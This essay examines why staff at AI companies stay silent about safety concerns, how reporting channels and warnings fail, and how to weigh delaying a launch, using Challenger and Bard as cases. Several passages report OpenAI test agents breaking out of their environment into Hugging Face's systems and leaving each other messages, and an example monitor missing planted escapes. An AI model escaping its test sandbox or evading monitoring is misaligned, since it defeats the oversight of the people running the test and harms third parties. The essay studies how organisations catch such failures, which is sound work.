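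Suppose instead that the person who needed one other speaker needs two. The first person still speaks, but nobody else will speak after hearing only one person, so the other nine say nothing. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and all ten are as worried as before. A manager who counts objections would find ten in the first meeting and one in the second, and would probably conclude that the second team was happy with the launch except for one difficult member.

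Departures can have the same effect. If the person with a threshold of 0 leaves the original team, none of the remaining nine speaks. If the person with a threshold of 4 leaves instead, four people speak and five keep quiet.

The chair of the second meeting could restart the chain by asking any one of the nine silent people for an opinion. An honest answer would bring the number of speakers to two, both of the people who need two would join in, and everyone else would follow. Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s also suggest that a single ally makes a large difference. Participants who heard a group give an obviously wrong answer went along with it far less often when one other person gave the right answer.

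In Granovetter's model, people can stay silent even when they know what everyone else thinks. Ten people may know that they agree and still say nothing, because each wants at least two others to speak first. But their silence can easily lead a newcomer to think that she is the only one with doubts, which is how pluralistic ignorance begins. Real thresholds also depend on who has spoken, because one objection from the head of security may encourage people more than three from recent graduates. Companies can rarely measure thresholds, so the model is more useful for explaining a silent meeting than for predicting one.

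### What happens to engineers who object

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected 115 survey responses from software practitioners about ethical concerns at work, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Participants chose to take part because they had such concerns, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the concerns are. They are more informative about what people did once they had a concern.

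Concerns were easier to settle when they required less of the company. An engineer who found a fault in software for simulating construction cranes got an enthusiastic response and a large investigation, which traced the problem to a data-entry error. Another engineer worked on a program that rounded the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He suggested flagging borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. An employee of a payday lender never raised his concern, because he objected to the whole business and saw no point in asking the founders to close it.

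The same difference exists at an AI company. A security engineer who reports that the software server can reach the internet is asking for a repair, while a colleague who thinks the company shouldn't train its next model is asking it to give up its main source of future income.

Money and immigration status also affected who could risk objecting. One interviewee found it easier to act because he had received a life insurance payment after his father's death. Another explained that Indian workers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs may have to find new ones very quickly or leave the United States. A company that relies on people to volunteer objections may therefore hear mainly from employees who are citizens and have savings.

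Several respondents told Widder and colleagues that a friendly workplace made it harder to speak up. One explained that the boss was "a friendly chap". An interviewee found it easier to speak up when working remotely, because he cared less about what his manager thought of him. This is good evidence that loyalty can silence people even when nobody threatens them, although it comes from only a handful of answers.

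People whose job is to raise concerns have their own difficulties. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. Many of those contacted declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or their company's legal advice, and four participants refused to be recorded.

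The ethics staff mostly described their colleagues as agreeable, but product managers controlled the time and money and often consulted the ethics staff only when a launch was close. Companies judged employees by measures such as revenue and number of users, so delaying a launch could hurt someone's career, while the harm it prevented was hard to prove. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics staff relied on; one intern had three bosses in three months.

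This left individuals to bear the risk. Dave (a pseudonym) left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to have to blow the whistle if a serious problem appeared near a launch, and saw no protection for doing so. Others learned to disguise their concerns. Kate (also a pseudonym) rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and told them she was there to help make a better product. That may well get a problem fixed, but a manager who hears only about product quality will not know that an employee thinks the product is unjust.

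A larger survey suggests that discomfort is widespread among developers. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo used a 2024 survey of 421 software developers. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. These answers about an imagined dilemma are only a rough guide to behaviour, since people may show more or less courage in a real one than they predict.

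None of these studies focused on frontier AI companies, where the work is more secret, the pay is higher and many staff joined because they were worried about the technology.

### Pressures at AI companies

Equity gives AI staff an unusual amount to lose. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million in shares that she can't yet sell, and she thinks there is a 5% chance she would lose them all if she raised an unwelcome objection. Her expected loss from objecting is $100,000, even if nobody has threatened her. If she is right, most of the benefit goes to other people.

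OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and tied their equity to it. William Saunders signed to keep the right to sell his shares, TIME reported. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, believing that this would cost him millions of dollars. In 2024, after Vox published a story about the terms, OpenAI said that it would not take back equity from employees who criticised it. It also told Saunders that it did not intend to enforce his agreement, but he still thought that he might lose his shares for giving TIME an interview.

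These agreements covered people who were leaving, but they probably also affected those who stayed, because former colleagues could no longer speak candidly about why they had left. Saunders and Kokotajlo said that broad confidentiality agreements made it risky to speak publicly even without the non-disparagement terms. AI companies should keep some information secret, such as unrepaired security flaws. But employees can't always tell whether a concern counts as confidential, so it's safest for them to assume that it does.

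Press offices restrict researchers in a more ordinary way. Large companies commonly require employees to get permission for interviews, and communications staff may ask to approve a podcast before its release. A researcher who used an interview about her technical work to say that the whole industry should stop might keep her job but be refused permission for another interview. Companies have a reasonable motive for these rules, since audiences tend to treat an employee's opinion as the company's. Researchers can still write internal memos, but outsiders who hear only approved interviews are likely to underestimate how worried the researchers are.

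Some people keep quiet to protect their credibility. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said in the article republished by The Irish Times that people had long avoided speaking publicly because they feared seeming "too alarmist, too extreme". Leahy campaigns from outside the companies, but his account agrees with the journalist Jasmine Sun's observation that "doomers" have low status in Silicon Valley.

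Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published video testimonies in 2026 that include the claim that companies celebrate the people who build models more than those who urge caution. This is plausible because a launch has a date and a list of people to thank, while nobody can be sure that a cautious colleague prevented an accident. What Ali and colleagues heard about promotions at technology companies also supports the claim. Still, testimonies can't establish how widespread the problem is. A company could find out more by comparing the later promotions of staff who delayed a release with those of staff who shipped on time.

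Well-known cases also affect what people expect to happen if they speak up. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) reports that Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned her case as evidence of the risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* also describes how Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended this by saying that individual workers had moved into product teams. That could bring ethics staff closer to decisions, but it could also leave each of them as the only ethics worker among colleagues trying to meet a launch date.

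### How much dissent is already open

The companies deny that they suppress disagreement, and recent events give that denial some support. OpenAI told the New York Times in 2024 that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, staff at several companies urged their top executives to pause AI development until it had proper safeguards. In an Anthropic group chat, one employee wrote of Coxon's warning, "It's what we've all been saying." Sam Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people who attended.

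That message is hard to reconcile with pluralistic ignorance, at least among the members of the chat, who knew that others agreed with them. Evan Hubinger has publicly estimated the chance that AI kills everyone, which is further evidence that a safety researcher at Anthropic can state an extreme-sounding opinion under his own name.

The reporting relied on about a dozen employees across the companies, and people who talk to journalists are less likely than their colleagues to keep quiet. Much of the discussion they described also took place in encrypted chats and at private dinners, where decision makers might not hear it.

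Staff who argue openly about the future of AI may still keep quiet about a problem with a particular test, so a company should not take the open argument as proof that it would hear about the problem. In Milliken and colleagues' interviews, the topic that people most often felt unable to raise was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, compared with 20% for ethics or fairness. A researcher who says that AI might kill everyone isn't criticising anyone in the room, and the chief executive may have said something similar. If she says that the monitoring tool doesn't work, she is criticising the person who built it, who may be sitting next to her.

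### Comparing the remedies

Four inexpensive changes to the way a team works could each help with part of the problem.

| Remedy | Reason for silence that it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes down a view before the discussion | Pluralistic ignorance and fear of going first | Good in laboratory experiments, less direct for real teams | About ten minutes |
| The leader speaks last | Fear of contradicting the boss | Mostly indirect | Almost nothing |
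| Anonymous poll | Fear of punishment | Recommended by researchers, but weak in small teams | An hour or two, and no easy way to ask follow-up questions |
| Visible answers to earlier concerns | Belief that speaking is useless | Interviews support the diagnosis more than the cure | Several hours a month |

Asch found that people conformed far less when they could write their answers privately. Writing also removes the problem of thresholds, because nobody can wait for somebody else to go first. The torpedo-fuse experiment described earlier tested a complete premortem, so we can't tell from it how much the writing contributed. Whoever collects the answers should read all of them to the group. If the leader reads them alone and reports the "main themes", the team may never hear a concern that only one person holds, and won't learn how many members are worried.

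Leaders should speak last because people tend to soften bad news for those above them. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies of this habit. Speaking last helps little if the leader has already sent an email praising the plan, or if everyone knows that her bonus depends on the launch date. In that case she could leave the room for the first half hour.

An anonymous poll protects people less than its name suggests. In a team of six, only one person may know that a safeguard fails in Portuguese, so the concern identifies its author. Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey was not anonymous in this sense either, since the company could contact the five dissenters about their answers. A method called randomised response offers stronger protection. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single yes reveals anything certain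 about the person who gave it. If a share y of the answers is yes, the estimated share of people who would truthfully say yes is

2y − 1

With 26 yes answers from 40 people, y is 0.65 and the estimate is 30%. But the coin tosses add so much noise that the 95% range runs from about 0% to 60%. The method is practical for a department of several hundred people but nearly useless for one team.

A rule against retaliation is easy to adopt, but employees may not trust it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred US government employees from using official channels for dissent, although most agencies forbid retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only 25% for its speak-up culture, because its framework refers to a "Raising Concerns Policy" without guaranteeing anonymity or freedom from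 retaliation. The grade is based on the framework's text, so it doesn't measure how managers behave.

Only one of the four remedies, visible answers, deals directly with the belief that speaking up is useless. OpenAI's framework partly provides them. It promises to document relevant reports to the Safety Advisory Group and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. A team could more simply keep a shared list of concerns, each with a decision, a reason and a date. The list should include the concerns that the manager rejected. An engineer who reads "we know the alarm fails at night and are accepting the risk for this test" may disagree, but she knows that somebody read her message. If every answer is a refusal, though, the list will reinforce the belief that speaking up is useless.

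If a company can make only one change to a single meeting, having people write down their views before the discussion is probably the best choice, because it takes little effort and works even when people don't especially trust the leader. If a team already has years of unanswered complaints, another round of writing will probably annoy people, and the manager should answer the old complaints first.

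### Silent or satisfied

A quiet meeting is weak evidence that no one is worried unless we know how often worried people speak up. Suppose a manager initially thinks each member of her team has a 50% chance of being worried. If worried people speak up four times in five, someone who says nothing has about a 17% chance of being worried. If they speak up only one time in ten, the chance is about 47%, barely lower than her initial estimate.

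She can estimate that rate from small problems. Suppose the logs show that staff dismissed 20 crash warnings from a monitoring tool last month, and that they mentioned only five of the crashes to anyone. The team then reports about a quarter of the minor faults it notices. The rate may differ for serious faults, because people may feel more obliged to report them or more afraid to. But if a team never mentions a crashed monitor, she has no reason to think it would mention something more embarrassing. A fall in the number of reported errors could also mean that people are reporting fewer of the errors they notice.

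Managers easily assume that if nobody complains, there are no problems. One director told Ali and colleagues that ethical issues rarely surfaced because his company was well managed. But outside academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Comparing public and private answers is a better check. If one person on a team of twelve objects to a launch aloud but seven object in an anonymous poll, at least six are keeping their objections to themselves. If only one objects both times, the others may be satisfied, or they may not trust the poll. Talking to people who have left can help show which it is, provided they are free to speak and have nothing to lose by it, which was not the case under OpenAI's old exit terms.

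A manager can also ask each person privately what would make them want to postpone the launch. People who have thought about the risks and are comfortable with launching can usually name something, such as a failed trial of the alarm, and explain why they don't expect it to happen. If all twelve say only that everything looks fine, she still doesn't know what they think.

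## Carrying a concern to someone who can stop the work

An engineer with a concern usually raises it with someone who can't stop a launch. Her manager may agree but still have to convince a director, who then has to convince an executive. Companies offer other channels, partly so that one unhelpful manager can't block a concern. Before choosing one, she needs to know who will receive her concern, whether that person is also responsible for the release date, and what she will hear back.

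### Who receives a concern

Line managers are the obvious people to tell first, because they know the system and can often get a broken alarm repaired the same day. But many also have a deadline to meet, and few can delay a release on their own.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the other channels in detail. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed the companies and read their policies. Google DeepMind reported no changes since the previous survey and xAI did not answer the new one, so most details about those two companies come from the institute's winter 2025 survey.

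| Company | Who can receive a concern | Are they responsible for the release date? | What the reporter hears back |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal and compliance staff, HR, the board, an outside hotline | Legal and HR staff are not; the leaders who rule on safety advice usually are | Acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 |
| Anthropic | An outside reporting service and an anonymous two-way channel, among others | Unclear for the officer in charge of the safety framework | The institute credited no deadlines |
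| Google DeepMind | A dedicated officer, compliance, legal and HR staff, the board, an outside party | Mostly not, but it is unclear who could halt a release | The institute credited almost no deadlines |
| Meta | An outside hotline now; senior AI and risk staff under a planned protocol | One of the planned recipients is | The institute credited no deadlines |
| xAI | Managers, legal and HR staff | Managers may be | No deadlines |

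California law separately entitles some people who report a catastrophic danger internally to monthly updates.

Lawyers, HR staff and hotline operators rarely have a launch to deliver, but they usually can't stop one. Most people who can stop a launch have also promised to deliver it, and Meta's planned protocol shows how hard this conflict is to avoid. Reports about catastrophic risks or breaches of its safety framework would all end up with an internal governance function, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who also runs the division that builds the models. With three recipients, no one person can quietly drop a report, but Wang would still be judging concerns about his own division's work.

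Legal departments have a different conflict of interest. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected in late 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a concern became a dispute. The company has since updated its policy and told the institute that OpenAI's board and HR department also have roles.

A designated officer can be more independent if the company chooses the right person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the frameworks of 12 companies on whether they put an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, three others scored 25%, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 0%. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, so he was checking work he also helped to direct.

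Safety review groups know enough to judge a technical concern, but they mostly advise. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not determine whether any body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Its reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases and that xAI's framework names no advisory or oversight body.

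Outside evaluators can raise concerns without risking a promotion, but they often get involved late and don't control how the company reports their findings. OpenAI told the institute that many of its staff had been using its model for some time before outsiders finished testing it. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish what they learn before a release, and OpenAI has the final say on what appears in its system cards, as Google DeepMind does for its model cards. A concern that an employee shares with an evaluator may therefore go straight back to the company.

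### How a warning changes on the way up

People dislike delivering bad news, even when they did nothing to cause it. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser asked participants to tell another student to phone home for some news. Participants who knew the news was bad were less likely to mention what kind it was than those who knew it was good. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

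In the experiment, people could pass on the request and leave out the reason for it. A manager could do the same by telling a director that somebody should look at the monitoring logs, without adding that an engineer thinks the agent is getting out. The director would have no reason to look today instead of next week. A laboratory study of students doesn't show how often this happens in companies, but an employee whose boss wants good news has more reason to soften a message than Rosen and Tesser's participants did.

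People who summarize a warning can leave out the danger without meaning to. For example, an engineer might test a monitor before a launch and write a report that passes through three people.

| Writer | What the writer reports |
|---|---|
| Engineer | "The monitor missed two of ten planted escapes. I don't know why, and I only tried one kind." |
| Team lead | "The monitor caught eight of ten escapes. We're looking into the others." |
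| Director | "Monitoring works, with some gaps." |
| Launch manager | "Monitoring: green." |

Nobody in this chain lied, but the first summary left out the engineer's uncertainty about the cause, and the second left out the numbers. With only ten trials, the monitor's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but an executive who reads "green" can't know that. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this problem uncertainty absorption. People pass on their conclusions instead of the evidence, so their readers can no longer judge either one.

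A page full of green entries can also be alarming once somebody does the arithmetic. If a launch has 20 independent risks and each has a 3% chance of causing a serious problem, the chance of at least one serious problem is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

Each risk owner can honestly report a low risk, and nobody has the job of adding them up.

Different teams may also hold different parts of a warning, as OpenAI's did in the weeks before the break-in. A shared record would help teams find each other's reports, but it would also let more people read about unrepaired security flaws, so companies have good reason to restrict it. As a compromise, a company could give a few people access to every team's reports and make looking for connections part of their job.

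A reorganisation can remove the person handling a concern. Meta cut hundreds of AI jobs in October 2025, and Transformer cites reports that the cuts fell particularly heavily on safety and privacy staff who reviewed projects for risks. An employee who had sent a concern to one of those reviewers might have had to raise it again with someone who knew nothing about it. Companies can reduce this risk by having staff send concerns to a role instead of a named colleague, and by requiring every departing reviewer to hand over open cases.

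### The e-mails at OpenAI

Decision makers sometimes receive a warning and continue the work anyway. In September 2026 the New York Times reported, in an article republished by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

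The Times had seen messages between the employees and the executives. Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had been raising concerns about the tests for months and had asked about vulnerabilities in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security, had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In the Times's account, he did not address why the executives had answered the e-mails as they did.

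Outside researchers had similar trouble. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a bug that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. The foundation's Patrick Wardle said that the report languished in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted friends at the company and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer. They all responded, and OpenAI fixed the bug and paid the foundation $500.

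Stuckey first sent Hacktron, the security firm that had found a way into OpenAI's systems in July, a message calling it "pretty sad" that its researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Both reports eventually led to a response, but Wardle had to use personal contacts that most people who find a bug don't have. A new employee without friends in security might have the same problem inside the company.

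The article doesn't establish that the executives' reply caused the break-in. It doesn't specify which tests the employees meant, what protections they wanted or exactly when they wrote. Better monitoring might have caught the agents in time, or it might have produced another alert that staff explained away. The employees also may not have known about every change the company made.

Hindsight also makes a warning look more exceptional than it was. Suppose staff send executives 40 warnings a year about tests, and the executives reject 30 of them. After an accident, a journalist could probably find a rejected warning that resembled it, even if most of the rejections were sensible. To judge the executives fairly, we would need to know how many other warnings they received and how they decided which to reject.

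The e-mails are much better evidence about the channel, because they show that the executives received the concern, understood it well enough to answer it, and gave the schedule as their reason for going ahead. A hotline that delivered the same message to the same people would not have helped. OpenAI does sometimes act on staff concerns, however. The Times also reported that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. By then it had the break-ins to explain, which may have made the concern much harder to reject.

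### Google's review of Bard

The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google reviewers had earlier that year recommended blocking the imminent release of Bard, the company's first public chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. According to people familiar with the process, the director of their group removed the recommendation from the risk evaluation and played down the severity of the risks before decision makers could consider the warning.

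The director disputed that description. She told the newspaper that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. These accounts are partly compatible, because someone can add to a list of risks and still delete the recommendation to stop. An executive who reads the longer list might think the reviewers were content to proceed.

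Google could easily have avoided this dispute by attaching the reviewers' original text to the director's version, so that decision makers could see what she changed and ask why. This would not have helped the two OpenAI employees, whose words had already reached the executives unedited. Those employees needed someone else with the authority to slow the tests, preferably someone who had not promised a release date.

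### How outsiders grade the channels

The Future of Life Institute scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, which it groups into five areas.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
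| Concerns specific to AI | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The scores of the first three companies differ too little to matter much. The institute gives 0 when it has no information, so a company that doesn't disclose a good system can score as low as one that has no system. xAI scored low because it disclosed little and because it told the institute in 2025 that its policy covered only violations of the law. An xAI employee who thought a lawful test was dangerous would have had no clear right to use the channel.

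The fourth row matters most for judging whether the channels work, and it is almost empty. No company got any credit for measuring its results, such as how many reports it resolved, how quickly, and whether the people who made the reports later suffered for it. Meta's score of 2 comes entirely from its staff training.

OpenAI's case shows that a good score doesn't guarantee that a concern will be received well. The institute gave OpenAI's policy full marks for protecting people who report inadequate risk management or pressure to release a model despite dangerous risks. The two employees' e-mails closely fit that description. They wrote to executives, and we don't know whether they also used the formal channel, so the episode is not a direct test of the policy. But an employee who read the policy would have expected the company to respond better to such a concern. The institute stopped collecting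 evidence on 3 June 2026, before the break-in and the article.

It also examines each company's record. Its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who faces fines of $50,000 for each breach. They also noted that OpenAI had fired an executive who opposed a planned erotica feature, although OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Such cases are hard to grade because some of the complaints the institute lists have little to do with AI safety, and a judge dismissed one of the listed whistleblowing claims against Google.

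*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded what 12 companies promise in their safety frameworks. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 75%. Seven companies scored nothing for internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" often left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, so an engineer with a concern might not know whom to take it to.

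The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who report problems, asks whether staff know and trust the reporting channels. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the insiders interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system. Some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and another felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. At least one former insider claimed that managers were automatically told when someone took whistleblowing training. If so, the training might discourage the people who needed it.

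AIWI doesn't report how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and people who distrust their employers may be more likely to answer a whistleblowing group. Its findings can't show how common mistrust is, but they are a good reason for companies to ask their own staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymised survey, with a target of at least 70% agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear.

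AIWI distinguishes publishing a whistleblowing policy from publishing evidence that it works. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic has since published one too. Publishing evidence that a policy works is fairly common in other industries. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

A low number of reports in such statistics isn't necessarily good news. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits. Reporting may have let companies fix problems early, or well-run companies may encourage more reporting.

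### What a better route costs

A way to raise concerns without going through a manager is most useful if it leads to someone who can stop the work and has no stake in the launch. For example, a company could let its head of security pause any test for 48 hours and have a board member decide on any longer pause. This would have given OpenAI's two employees someone else to go to. Some complaints would be mistaken, and managers might resent hearing about problems from above. The company can make both less likely by encouraging, but not requiring, people to try their manager first.

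The deadline for answering a concern should depend on the work it is about. OpenAI's policy would be far too slow for a test that lasts four days. If someone had reported a concern on 27 June 2026, the day of the alert, OpenAI would have had until 4 July to acknowledge it and until 27 July to give an update. The agents began breaking into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. For a concern about a test, the deadline should be the start of the next run, and the reply should include a decision and a reason. If a company gets 200 such concerns a year and each takes three hours to answer, it needs 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year. Some tests will also start late, which is a bigger drawback than the staff time.

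A log for the board would make it harder for executives to refuse concerns unnoticed. The board can't read everything, so the log could show totals for routine concerns and the full text of any concern that someone responsible for the release date refused. Under that rule, OpenAI's board would have received the e-mails about monitoring. However, staff may write less frankly if they expect directors or a court to read their words, and managers may settle awkward matters by phone to keep them out of the log.

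Anonymity protects people but makes their concerns harder to investigate. An anonymous note that "the tests aren't monitored properly" is almost useless if nobody can ask which tests. Of the five companies, the Future of Life Institute credits only Anthropic with a channel that lets investigators and an anonymous reporter write to each other. This is better than a one-way form, but each answer narrows down who the reporter could be, especially on a small team. The reporter should be able to stop answering without the company closing the case. Before asking her for evidence, investigators should look for it in the logs, where any of her colleagues could have found it.

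A company can also test its channels. With the board's prior agreement, a few volunteers could submit 20 invented but realistic concerns through different managers and hotlines. Someone would then compare what they wrote with what the decision maker received. If 14 arrived with their meaning intact, the success rate would be 70%, although with so few trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The test would take time, and some people would be annoyed to learn that they had worked on a fake concern. But the company could find out where warnings get lost before this happens to a real one.

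## Deciding what to do about a warning

The same accident can follow whether a warning never reaches decision makers or they hear it and overrule it, but the two problems need different fixes. A better channel for warnings might have helped the OpenAI leaders who did not know that agents were leaving each other messages, but not the executives who had already read and answered the e-mails about monitoring.

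Overruling a warning can be the right decision. Employees can be wrong, and if any one of them could veto a launch, the company would launch very little. But the decision maker should be able to explain what outweighed the warning and why.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose that the work will fail with chance p if it goes ahead now, and that a failure would cause a loss L. A delay costs C and removes a share r of the risk. Going ahead has an expected loss of p × L, while delaying has an expected loss of C + p × (1 − r) × L. Delay is therefore the better choice when

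p × r × L > C

which is the same as saying that p must be greater than C/(r × L).

If a delay costs $1 million and a failure would cost $50 million, then C = 1 and L = 50. If the delay would remove 80% of the risk, it is worth its cost whenever the chance of failure is above 2.5%. If it would remove only 10%, the chance of failure must be above 20%.

The five people preparing the sealed test gave estimates that averaged 5%, 5.7% or 11.6%, depending on the method. All three figures are between 2.5% and 20%, so with these costs the choice of average doesn't change the decision. The decision depends heavily on whether the delay would remove most of the risk or hardly any, and that depends on what people would do with the time. Replacing a faulty server might remove most of the risk, while waiting a week and then running the same test removes none.

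A smaller measure is often better than a full delay. Suppose the team could run the test with fewer tools, which would remove 60% of the risk and cost 0.2. This is worth doing if p is above 0.7%, and the full delay is better only if p is above 8%. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar approach. The company paused employees' access to a model for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed, then restored limited access with new tests, closer monitoring and more control for users.

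The rule also assumes that the decision maker counts the whole loss. If a developer expects to bear only a tenth of the damage from a failed test because most of it would fall on another company, it will act as if L were 5. Its threshold for the 80% delay then rises from 2.5% to 25%. Staff who count the other company's losses will favor the delay at a much lower probability than their executives will, even if they all agree on how likely a failure is.

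### Pausing alone

AI companies often argue that a pause by one of them achieves little while its rivals continue. In the rule's terms, they are claiming that r is small. If five companies are equally likely to build the first model that causes some disaster, one company's pause removes at most a fifth of the risk, and less if the other four speed up. The pause could even increase the risk if the company that stops is more careful than those that overtake it, in which case r is negative and no value of p justifies stopping.

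The argument is much weaker for accidents that a company causes itself. When OpenAI stops a badly isolated test, no rival runs that test in its place, so r can be close to 1. Executives who cite competition as a reason to continue such a test are really talking about C, the cost of falling behind.

Even for shared dangers, a small r may be enough if the loss is very large. With r = 0.1 and C = 1, a loss of 5,000 lowers the threshold to 0.2%. A pause may also change what rivals do. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Anthropic release no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or somebody else caught up. That pause would have ended on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. A company risks little by trying such an informal truce and can easily end it.

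A joint pause removes more of the risk, and no company falls behind the others. If r rose to 0.8 and C fell to 0.5, the threshold would be 1.25%. This is roughly the argument for the common safety standards that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed late in 2026. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability, so the more cautious ones would no longer be at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards.

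Limits are hard to agree on without a shared measure. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI published for its own models, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

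### Who has to prove what

Often the evidence is too thin to show whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose a delay is justified when p, the chance of an escape, is above 2.5%, and the agent has stayed inside its test environment in all of 20 trial runs. p could still be anywhere from zero to about 14%. Nobody can prove from these runs that the risk is too high, and it would take 119 clean runs to prove that it is low enough, so the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

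On the evening before NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints and let hot gas escape. The company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier launch, and the forecast for the morning was far colder. NASA managers attacked the reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

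A contractor normally had to show that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected to the launch, later testified that at the meeting they were instead asked to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't. The seals had been damaged most on the coldest launch, but there was also some damage on a launch at 75°F, and the engineers did not compare the flights that had damage with those that had none.

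The presidential commission that investigated the accident made that comparison. All four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest launches would be among the seven with damage would have been about 0.3%. The commission knew what it was looking for, and the engineers had only a few hours. But the case also shows that a heavier burden of proof doesn't make people find better evidence when they have little time to look for it.

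### How a warning sign becomes normal

NASA and Thiokol had known about damaged O-rings since the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers came to accept it. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, identified a cause and calculated that the seal could survive worse. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, so the same damage was less alarming when it happened again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to expect a condition they once treated as a warning because they have repeatedly survived it.

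The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 38%.

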